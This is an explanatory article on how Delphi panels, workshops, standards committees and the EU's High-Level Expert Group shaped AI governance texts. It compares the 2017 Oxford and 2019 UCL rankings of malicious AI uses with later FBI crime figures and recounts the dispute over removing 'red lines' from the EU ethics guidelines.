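# How Structured Expert Processes Have Shaped AI Governance Documents and Standards

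## How Delphi panels, workshops and standards committees reach agreement

A structured expert process is a procedure with fixed rules for choosing experts, collecting their judgements and combining those judgements into a single text or set of numbers. Governments and researchers use such processes when they must decide before firm evidence is available, or when a question depends partly on values, so no evidence could settle it. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises many questions of both kinds. Much of the text that now governs AI, including definitions, lists of risks, technical standards and parts of laws, began as the work of organised expert groups.

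Some of these groups never meet, and their members answer questionnaires without knowing who else is answering. Others meet for years and argue over single words. The organisers choose whom to invite, what to ask and how much agreement to require, and these choices help determine which views reach the published text. Researchers have studied the Delphi method far more closely than the other procedures.

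### The Delphi method

A Delphi is a survey that runs over several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The method originated at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds to existing work on pooled forecasts in 1953. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". RAND's long-range technology forecasts, issued in 1964, made the method widely known.

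*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three problems with group meetings. The person who talks most sways the group, although how much someone talks has little to do with how much they know. Much of the talk serves members' own interests rather than the problem, and the group presses dissenters to conform. Delphi addresses each of these. Anonymity hides who is senior or loud. Controlled feedback, in which the organisers send everyone a summary between rounds, reduces irrelevant talk. The group's result is a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer when all the answers are put in order), so nobody has to give way to produce it and every member's answer counts towards it.

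*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classic form of a Delphi panel. In the first round, the experts get an open question and name the issues they think matter. The organisers merge the replies into a questionnaire that asks for numbers, such as the year by which an event has an even chance of having happened. They send every expert the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. An expert whose answer falls outside the middle half may have to give reasons, which the organisers circulate anonymously. Everyone answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing.

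Experts' answers can stop changing while they still disagree, and Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to add rounds to try to force agreement among people who have good reasons to differ. They suggest five to twenty experts from different fields and generally no more than three rounds. Many organisers take shortcuts, most commonly by skipping the open round and writing the questions themselves. This saves time, but it gives the panel no chance to say that the questions are the wrong ones.

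### A worked example

Suppose seven experts estimate the chance of a certain kind of AI accident within five years. Their first answers, in per cent, are 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60. The median is 10 and the mean is 16. The middle half runs from 5 to 20, so the organisers ask the experts at 2 and 60 for their reasons. In the second round the answers are 5, 8, 8, 10, 10, 15 and 30. The median is still 10, but the mean has fallen to about 12 and the middle half now runs only from 8 to 15.

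Whether the panel has reached consensus depends on the consensus threshold, the share of the panel that must agree before an item counts as agreed. Suppose the organisers decided beforehand that 70 per cent of the answers must lie within five points of the median. Four of the seven do in the first round (57 per cent) and six do in the second (86 per cent), so the organisers can report a consensus at 10 per cent. That report would be accurate, but it would leave out the expert who still puts the chance at 30 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the same answers would give no consensus. There is no standard threshold. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of European AI policy, used three, grading agreement as high above 80 per cent, medium above 70 and low above 60.

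Readers also cannot tell from the numbers why the outlier moved from 60 to 30. The expert may have read a colleague's argument and seen a mistake, or may have lost confidence on seeing six people far below. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, one set of panels answered again with no feedback, another saw only averages, and a third saw only the other members' reasons. Members who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but the changes they made tended to be towards the right answer. Members in the other two conditions changed their forecasts more, without becoming more accurate. Experts in a Delphi that feeds back only medians therefore learn little beyond where the group stands. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend that organisers collect reasons from the whole panel, not only from the extremes.

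### The Policy Delphi

Conventional Delphi seeks agreement on a technical estimate. In 1969 Murray Turoff, an American systems analyst, reversed that aim with the Policy Delphi, which sets out to bring disagreements into the open. In his chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), he argued that a policy question has no experts, only "informed advocates and referees". He thought a decision-maker does not want a panel to make the decision, but needs to see every option with the best arguments for and against it.

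A policy Delphi has six phases, in which the organisers state the issue, collect the options, take first positions, draw out the reasons for disagreements, have the panel weigh those reasons, and ask it to reconsider the options. Participants rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and for how much they trust it. Turoff left out a neutral answer because he wanted people to think an issue through to a position, though they could decline to judge. An option that most of the panel finds desirable but unworkable is useful because it usually starts an argument that produces new options. A panel may begin in agreement and end divided, which Turoff considered a kind of education. He meant the exercise to prepare for the work of a small committee, which would draw on the positions laid out by ten to fifty people.

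The organisers of a Delphi panel have a great deal of power. They word the statements, and Turoff noted that votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording. They also summarise the comments and may add their own where the panel neglects an issue, though Turoff told them to do this sparingly. The anonymity is also incomplete. Ojanen and colleagues kept participants unknown to one another but had to know who had answered to match replies across the two rounds.

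### Workshops, advisory groups and standards committees

Most expert texts on AI come from groups whose members meet. These groups differ mainly in who writes the text, whether members can stay anonymous, and what the group counts as agreement.

| Process | Who writes the text | Anonymity | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The organisers, from the answers | Yes, among panel members | A threshold that the organisers choose |
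| Policy Delphi | The organisers | Yes, among panel members | None needed; the product is a map of positions |
| Workshop | The organisers or a few lead authors, usually afterwards | None in the room, though the write-up may omit who said what | Often nothing formal |
| Advisory group | The members or a drafting team, often with officials' help | None; the membership is usually public | The members' assent to a joint text |
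| Standards committee | Experts whom national bodies nominate, under a project leader | None; objections go into the minutes | The chair's finding of consensus, then national votes |

A workshop gives the report's writers the most freedom. A day or two of discussion produces more material than a report can hold, and attendees whose points are left out of the draft may have no formal way to object. Some workshops borrow from Delphi by using the nominal group technique, in which participants write down estimates alone, discuss them, and then estimate alone again. Rowe and Wright found no compelling evidence that the discussion makes the final estimates more accurate than those from an ordinary Delphi.

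An advisory group works for a public body, which appoints its members and sets its task. Because the members put their names to the result, each has some influence over the wording. If two or three of them cannot sign a sharper phrase, the group tends to choose one that everyone can.

Standards committees have the most elaborate rules. The two most important international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. The directives that govern their joint and separate work define consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important section of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

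The outcome depends heavily on the committee's leadership, which applies that definition. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if an important part of the concerned interests maintains it in minuted meetings, and the leaders decide case by case which interests those are. If the opposition qualifies, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, so it is not a veto. The objectors can appeal, and work continues during the appeal.

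The draft then goes to the national bodies for a twelve-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries committed to active work on the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only thirty participating members vote, twenty for and ten against, the draft meets the first condition but fails because a third of the votes are negative. If ten other countries also vote in favour, the negative share drops to a quarter and the draft passes. A negative vote without technical comments does not count, so a country whose objection is ethical or political must express it in technical terms. If a committee cannot settle everything in time, it can publish a lesser document, a Technical Specification, and leave the full standard for later.

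### How well groups judge

Pooling opinions has a modest mathematical advantage even without discussion. Dalkey pointed out that the median of a group's estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half of the members' estimates are. In 1968 his team at RAND tested whether interaction adds to this advantage. They asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, about 350 questions whose answers they would not know but could guess at, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one comparison, the questionnaire groups came closer on thirteen questions and the face-to-face groups on seven, a difference that is not statistically significant by itself. In another, feedback of medians improved the group's answer on eight questions out of twenty and worsened it on four. Discussion in small groups afterwards improved nine answers and worsened eight.

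Dalkey also found that, on average, the more widely answers were spread, the larger the error. But the correlation across individual questions was only 0.26, so close agreement on any one question is weak evidence that the answer is accurate.

Status causes some of the problems in open discussion. Turoff listed familiar committee problems, including domineering members, the difficulty of contradicting a superior in public, and reluctance to abandon a position once taken. He thought ten people should manage well enough if they have sufficient time and some assurance that their remarks will stay private, but that the problems get worse as committees grow and have less time.

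Groups can also fail to use facts that only one member knows. In a 1985 study, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among invented candidates for student president. Each student had some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had, and the best candidate stood out only if the group combined them. The groups mostly discussed the facts they already shared and tended to miss the best candidate. Anonymity does not solve this problem, and reporting a median does not tell members the facts behind each other's answers, which is another argument for circulating their reasons.

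The sharpest attack on Delphi came from inside RAND. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) reviewed about 150 studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He found that organisers had no repeatable procedure for choosing experts, that questions were often vague, and that panels gave snap judgements on complex matters. In many cases, lay people gave the same answers as experts. Above all, few studies checked their results against anything outside the panel, and Sackman called the panels' convergence "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He suggested that most Delphi results were probably invalid, but acknowledged that he had not proved it. He wanted institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it.

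Delphi's defenders answered Sackman in a whole issue of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reviews the dispute. Helmer dismissed Sackman's report as a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested on misconception, but admitted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and needed more research. Twiss, another participant, held that Sackman's conclusions themselves lacked empirical support. Turoff's view of Delphi as a way of organising communication, not a poll, implies a different reply, which is that the rules for good polling do not simply carry over. This reply works for a Policy Delphi but does not help a panel that offers its median as a forecast.

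OBrien sided with the critics on expertise. In one study, 26 specialists and 25 housewives gave very similar forecasts about communications services in the home. In another, 192 engineering students matched a panel of 58 senior scientists and administrators on how technology would change American values. Similar answers do not show that the experts were wrong. Rowe and Wright cite an experiment in which panels grew more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions. OBrien found one exception, which is perhaps the most instructive result for policy writers. Expert health planners produced better plans than consumers did, but the consumers' plans were more innovative, and the experts found the innovative plans unacceptable.

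The later evidence on accuracy favours Delphi, within limits. Rowe and Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi panels beat a simple average of separate opinions and two in which they did worse. Delphi beat ordinary meetings in five studies and did worse in one. However, only five of the twelve studies reported a clear and significant gain, and two of those may have used the same data. Their earlier review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Most of the experiments used students and questions with a known answer, whereas an AI governance panel usually has to write a definition, rank a list of dangers or draft a requirement, and these tasks have no known answer. The studies therefore support using Delphi for numerical estimates but do little to change Sackman's assessment of its use on value questions.

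### From expert text to rule

Expert texts have no legal force of their own. They acquire it by a few routes.

Legislators may copy experts' wording into law. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, defines an AI system in terms very close to those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The copied wording has the full force of law, but it does not change when the experts later revise their own text.

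A second route is the presumption of conformity, the legal rule that whoever follows a recognised standard is assumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In the EU this applies to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The presumption begins when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may show compliance in another way, but that takes more work and is less certain, so a committee's technical choices can in practice determine what a broadly worded law requires.

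The loosest way to use an expert text is to cite it as evidence. A regulator, court or parliament can cite one to show what careful practice looks like or what scientists currently believe, and remains free to disagree with it. International trade law gives more weight to standards such as ISO's. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that bases a product rule on an international standard is in a stronger position if another country complains that the rule is a disguised trade barrier.

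### Testing whether the result was borne out

Forecasts, lists of risks and standards succeed or fail in different ways, so each needs its own test.

Forecasts are judged by their accuracy. In 1970 about fifty doctors who worked with the Philips company's medical programme in Eindhoven estimated sickness absence among male employees as part of a Delphi. Linstone and Turoff report that when the company's records came in three months later, twelve of the sixteen estimates were within 10 per cent of the true figure and the other four within 30 per cent. Probabilities are harder to check, because the accident in the worked example could happen without making the panel's 10 per cent estimate wrong. Checking them takes many forecasts of 10 per cent, about one in ten of which should come true.

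One way to test a risk taxonomy, which sorts kinds of risk into categories, is to count how many of the harms that later occurred fit one of its categories. If eighty of a hundred later incidents fit, the taxonomy covered 80 per cent, and the other twenty show what the panel failed to foresee. A broad category such as "misuse" will cover almost anything, so a high score is meaningful only if the categories are specific.

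One test of rules and standards is uptake, meaning whether the people they address adopt them. Whatever the merits of his argument, Sackman's 1974 recommendation that governments and companies give up the Delphi method failed this test. Linstone and Turoff put the number of Delphi studies in the hundreds in 1969 and thought it might have passed a thousand by 1974, and researchers were still running Delphis on AI policy half a century later.

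## Workshops that ranked criminal and malicious uses of AI, 2017 to 2019

Two groups of experts met in England in 2017 and 2019 to identify how criminals and other hostile actors might use AI. Both workshops followed the usual pattern, and their lists are now old enough to compare with recorded crime.

### The Oxford workshop

On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a meeting in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The published list has 36 participants. Eleven worked at the chairs' institutes and seven at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft, with one person included in both counts. Most of the others were academics. Nobody on the list came from a police force or a government department.

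On the first day, the participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed threats and defences in small groups. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible, and this vote guided the writing of the report. Nobody voted on the threats, so the Oxford list does not rank them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) appeared a year later with 26 co-authors. They combined notes from the meeting with their own research and sent a draft to everyone who had attended. They warned that participants did not necessarily endorse all the findings, and that the co-authors still disagreed about a good deal. The report covered only deliberate harm, and only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. It excluded algorithmic bias, mass unemployment and careless races between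 developers.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorts threats by what the attacker damages. Digital security concerns computer systems, physical security concerns people and infrastructure, and political security concerns a society's ability to hold free and truthful debate. The report describes 19 kinds of attack (eight digital, five physical and six political), including automated hacking, drone swarms and state surveillance of dissidents. The domains overlap, since someone who hacks a car can also injure its driver.

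The report's argument about how AI would change threats starts from general properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can do the task many times over. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected existing threats to expand, because more people could afford to carry out attacks, and could do so more often and against more targets. They also expected new threats, either because AI can do things that people cannot (few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly) or because AI systems have weaknesses of their own. Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

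Phishing was their main example. A fraudster can send the same crude message to a million people, or research one person and write a message that this person is likely to believe. The second approach works better but takes skilled labour, so fraudsters have had to choose between scale and quality. Software that does the research and the writing would let them have both.

The report has four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits are proportionate. AI researchers should take possible misuse seriously when choosing what to work on, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security, where "red teams" attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points. A wider range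 of people should also join the discussion. Brundage and colleagues also asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication, a sensitive question in a field that shares most of its results.

This list is what one would expect from a group of AI researchers and people who study them. Much of it concerns how AI researchers should behave, and very little concerns what a detective, a bank or a victim should do. In the fourth recommendation, the group effectively admits that it was too narrow.

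### The University College London workshop

The second workshop had a different mix of people. The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL) invited 31 delegates to a two-day residential meeting in February 2019. Fourteen were academics, seven came from companies and ten from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the College of Policing. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes the workshop.

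The organisers first collected examples of crime involving AI from research papers, news reports and fiction. They briefed the delegates on four themes (prediction, fake content, surveillance and biometrics, and autonomous machines), then split them into groups of four to six people with mixed backgrounds. The groups rated the organisers' examples and could add their own. They looked up to fifteen years ahead and did not have to ask whether an act was already illegal, because laws can change.

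Each group judged every crime on four separate scales:

- harm to victims or society;
- criminal profit, meaning how far the criminal achieves the aim, whether that is money, terror or a ruined reputation;
- achievability, or how feasible the crime is;
- defeatability, which despite its name gives a high score to crimes that are hard to stop.

Delegates had to treat the scales as independent. When they rated harm, for instance, they assumed that the crime would succeed.

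The delegates rated the crimes using a simplified Q-sort, a technique that the psychologist William Stephenson set out in 1953. Each scale had a board with sixteen squares in seven columns, which were one, two, three, four, three, two and one squares high. The delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note, placed it on the board with the least worrying on the left and the most worrying on the right, and moved notes around as new crimes came up. The shape makes people concentrate on the extremes rather than on fine distinctions in the middle. A group that thought all the crimes equally harmful would still have had to put one at each end, so the scores show only how a crime compares with the others on the board.

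Caldwell and colleagues gave the columns values from −3 to +3, merged nearly identical crimes, averaged the groups' scores and made the four scales comparable. They then added achievability and defeatability to measure how likely a crime was to succeed, and harm and profit to measure its impact. The final score was the lower of the two sums. For example, a crime that scored 1.2 for harm and 0.6 for profit (a sum of 1.8) but −0.5 for achievability and 0.3 for defeatability (a sum of −0.2) would receive a final score of −0.2. Under this rule, even a very harmful crime cannot rank high if the delegates think it infeasible or easy to stop.

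| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Misuse of military robots; "snake oil" (selling fake AI services); data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from); learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; online eviction (shutting someone out of essential online services); tricking face recognition; market bombing (disrupting markets through patterns of trades) |
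| Low | Exploiting bias in algorithms; burglar robots; evading detection by AI; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forgery of art or music |

Impersonation ranked first, with high scores on all four scales, and forgery ranked last. The delegates doubted that software could detect impersonation in the long run, and thought the only defence might be for people to stop trusting what they see and hear.

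This exercise was less precise than it may appear. The paper's abstract gives eighteen crimes, while the text describes twenty, the number in UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). The text mentions six groups of delegates, but the caption of the main figure mentions five. Caldwell and colleagues say that they had too little data to analyse in detail how the groups differed, that some crimes were much broader than others, and that they were unsure how to weight the four scales. They advise readers to treat crimes in the same column of the final figure as equally worrying. Unlike in a Delphi, nobody answered anonymously, and the groups did not see one another's results and vote again.

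### Fraud and impersonation

The best recent figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first edition to count complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that involve AI. The center received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all reported losses.

The true share is probably larger. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that analysts applied the label only when the person complaining mentioned AI, and many victims do not know they were talking to a machine. Some may also blame AI wrongly. The Consumer Federation of America estimated the real cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this figure and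 the federation's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion seems to allow for victims who never report a crime, but not for those who never notice the AI.

Six of UCL's twenty crimes have a reasonably close match among the FBI's categories.

| UCL crime | Concern | Closest FBI category | Complaints mentioning AI, 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
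| Impersonation | High | "Distress" scams that imitate a relative | Not given | Over $5 million |
| Tailored phishing | High | Phishing and business email compromise | 938 | $40.5 million |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | Malware, ransomware and botnets | 70 | $1.9 million |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million |
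| Forgery | Low | Counterfeiting and copyright | 63 | $10.1 million |

The largest category, investment fraud, is missing from this table because UCL's list has no equivalent. It accounted for $632 million, or 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, the fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, and to make videos in which celebrities or company bosses appear to recommend an investment. The delegates were right about the technique but did not foresee its most lucrative use. Among other cases, they imagined a criminal posing as someone's child to get money from an elderly parent, which is now a recognised but small type of fraud. They were also right to worry about older people, since complainants aged 60 or over made 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints and bore 39 per cent of the losses.

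The mismatch arises partly because UCL sorted crimes by what the technology does, while the FBI sorts them by how the victim was cheated. The UCL list covers investment fraud only if one reads "impersonation" and "tailored phishing" broadly, and on that reading the two items would cover most online fraud.

Delegates expected impersonation for gain to work better against individuals than against institutions. Total losses fit this expectation, since AI-related investment fraud cost 21 times as much as AI-related business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. But business email compromise cost more per case, at about $224,000 compared with $145,000 for investment fraud.

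The Oxford argument about scale and quality has held up well. Fraudsters who run thousands of conversations, each made to look different, no longer have to choose between the two, as Brundage and colleagues predicted. They also thought that people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. The five categories that the FBI treats as cyber threats (botnets, data breaches, malware, ransomware and SIM swaps) made up less than 1 per cent of the $893 million. This supports their view less than it seems to, because ransomware victims usually cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

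### Cyberattacks, vehicles and weapons

UCL's delegates put learning-based cyberattacks in the medium group. They considered such attacks harmful and profitable but were less sure that anyone could carry them out. The Oxford group was more confident. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but expected attackers to start soon, if they had not already, and five of their eight digital scenarios involve automating parts of an attack. Later evidence fits the Oxford group's view better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. This evidence comes largely from AI companies' own security teams, who can see how people use their systems. The FBI's count of only sixteen AI-related ransomware complaints, with no recorded losses,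 is a poor measure of attackers' use of AI because it depends on what victims can see.

UCL put driverless vehicles as weapons in the high group, which is much harder to defend as a forecast. The Oxford report, looking five years ahead, also described terrorists using autonomous vehicles to cause crashes or deliver explosives. There is little sign of such attacks. The man who killed fourteen people with a truck in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 drove it himself. However, a count of internet complaints and a report on general-purpose AI are not the natural places to look for evidence of them.

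The delegates recognized that an attacker would have to override the car's safety systems, which takes more skill than driving, and that the barriers cities already use against ordinary vehicles would also stop driverless ones. They still rated the crime highly achievable, even though nobody could yet buy a fully driverless car. Recent events probably influenced them. Drivers had attacked crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017, and Caldwell and colleagues admit that contemporary news shaped the discussions and the ranking. UCL's fifteen-year forecast runs until 2034, so it may still come true, but police equipment bought because of the 2020 ranking would have had little use so far.

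Bengio and colleagues cover four kinds of malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Both workshops anticipated much of the first three, but neither listed the fourth. Brundage and colleagues discussed biology only as an example of another field whose research can be misused, although one participant worked for an organisation devoted to reducing biological risks. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

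### Sexual deepfakes

Neither workshop listed fake sexual images of real people as a separate threat. Bengio and colleagues now name them, along with scams, fraud and blackmail, as well-documented misuses of AI, but say that systematic data on how common these misuses are remains limited.

The omission is odd because face-swapped pornography began to spread on Reddit in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing. They mentioned it in the chapter on political security, as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and credited Reddit and other sites with slowing its spread. They did not discuss the harm to the people whose faces were used.

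Deepfakes were more than a year old by the time of the UCL workshop. The organisers' preparatory notes included blackmail with deepfake video, and the delegates discussed using fake evidence to blackmail people and ruin reputations. In each case the fake was a means to an end such as money or political influence.

If a delegate had proposed sexual deepfakes, they would probably have ranked low. AI-assisted stalking, which the delegates defined to include domestic abuse and coercive relationships, received a low harm score. Caldwell and colleagues explain that these crimes are extremely damaging but focus on one person at a time and cannot easily be carried out at scale. Across the exercise, severe harm to one person tended to score lower than vaguer harm to many. This reasoning overlooks that a cheap tool can enable a very large number of people to commit stalking or image abuse, even if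 each act has only one victim.

Who attended may also have affected the ranking. The organisations Caldwell and colleagues name include universities, security and police bodies, a retail trade association and technology companies, but no group that represents victims. A later British workshop, written up as *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, did identify child exploitation, along with fraud and online scams, as an area where criminals were automating and expanding their work.

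The FBI's statistics have a similar gap. Harassment and stalking ranks fifth among the AI-related crime types by number of complaints, ahead of romance fraud and fake technical support, but near the bottom by money lost. The bureau received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion (threats to publish someone's intimate images) in 2025, but it does not say how many involved AI and has no separate category for fake sexual images. Among complainants aged 17 or younger, 355 mentioned AI, and their combined losses came to only $126,391, a figure that leaves out almost all of the harm done to them.

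### Who used the reports

The clearest trace of the UCL ranking in British policing is *AI enabled future crime* (2020), which the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, published a month after the paper. Its text refers to "our sandpit participants", so the UCL team seems to have written it. It publicizes the ranking but doesn't show that any police force acted on it. UCL also issued a policy briefing. Ten of the delegates worked in the public sector, and they could have made changes after returning to the Home Office or the National Crime Agency without citing the ranking.

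The Oxford report's influence is easier to trace through people than through official documents. Caldwell and colleagues cited it as a useful overview and took up its call for wider participation. Five of its authors, including Brundage, informally reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

The Oxford report's question about withholding research had an early test in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version because it feared malicious use. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Oxford report, had been at OpenAI when the report came out. The report had asked researchers to consider this kind of restraint, though that does not prove it caused OpenAI's decision. The news broke during the UCL workshop and strengthened the delegates' belief that AI-written fake news was achievable, and that item ended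 up in the high group.

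## The EU's High-Level Expert Group and the AI Act

Unlike the two English workshops, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) worked for a lawmaker. The European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, appointed the group in 2018 and told it what to write. Some of the group's work later entered the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The members also argued over a list of AI uses that Europe should rule out altogether. The list was dropped from the group's guidelines, but part of it later appeared in the Act.

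### The members and their task

The Commission called for applications on 9 March 2018, and the group first met that June. It had to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, then policy and investment recommendations for the EU and its member states.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the 52 members. In slides for a talk at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and noted that only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, a news report on the guidelines, counted 26 industry members, half the group, by including lobbying associations. They also pointed out that the software company SAP was connected to the group through its own AI expert, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory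 board. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, was initially a member but had left by October 2018.

Nobody outside the Commission could check the members' interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because these contained personal data. It reports that Access Now, a digital-rights organisation in the group, also received money from technology companies.

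Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator at the Commission, gave the best defence of this mix in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that companies belonged in the group because they would have to put voluntary guidelines into practice. The rules of procedure also called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, so no one set of interests could impose its views. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead.

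The group had six months to produce a first draft and three more to finish. Smuha compares it with another Commission group, on digital technology and labour markets, which also had nine months but had only nine members and one report to write.

### The draft and the consultation

The High-Level Expert Group (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The group derived five ethical principles from the rights in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. From these it developed ten requirements for AI systems, and then a list of questions that a developer could answer about a particular system. The principle of autonomy, for example, led to a requirement for human oversight, and then to questions about who could overrule the system.

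The draft received more than 500 comments in six weeks. Many asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Others complained that the draft blurred law and ethics, which might suggest that a company could follow the guidelines instead of the law. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. The definition of trustworthy AI changed from having an ethical purpose and being technically robust to being lawful, ethical and robust, and the final version separated legal duties from ethical ones.

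The final Ethics Guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, contain four principles and seven requirements. The group had dropped the principle of beneficence ("do good"), which Smuha lists among the most disputed points, and had merged most of the ten earlier requirements in pairs.

| Draft, December 2018 | Final Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Human oversight; respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
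| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The Commission welcomed the Guidelines in an official Communication on the day they appeared. Smuha notes that the Commission rarely does this for an expert group, because every department has to agree.

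### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They organised several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

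The wording softened in two steps. Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in some of the group's workshops, describes a leaked earlier draft in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. That draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", listing uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft published in December, the section was called "Critical concerns raised by AI". Under that heading, the members admitted that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these uses raised concerns, and asked the public for its views. The group made this change before the public consultation opened, so the consultation cannot have caused it.

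Each item in the December section came with qualifications. The members wrote that scoring citizens endangers their freedom "especially" when it is disproportionate or breaches fundamental rights. They backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position on autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. They opposed automatic identification without consent unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly justified it. They were firmest about covert AI, writing that people must always know whether they are dealing with a machine. The part on citizens' rights, a few pages earlier, still contained an absolute ban: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government."

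In April the group moved the concerns from the chapter on principles to the end of the document, after the assessment list and next to examples of beneficial uses. Klöver and Fanta report that the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" no longer appeared anywhere in the document.

The final Guidelines kept part of the red-line idea in a new section on trade-offs. It says that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no acceptable trade-off exists the system "should not proceed in that form". Unlike a red line, this leaves the judgement to the developer. For example, a red line against scoring residents' behaviour would bar a city from building such a system, but under the final Guidelines the city's own staff would weigh the benefits against the harms and stop only if they found no acceptable balance.

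### Who removed them

Metzinger blamed the industry members, saying they had pressed for the term to be removed. Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, as the main figure. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) wrote in its statement on the Guidelines that "we've worked hard to find consensus".

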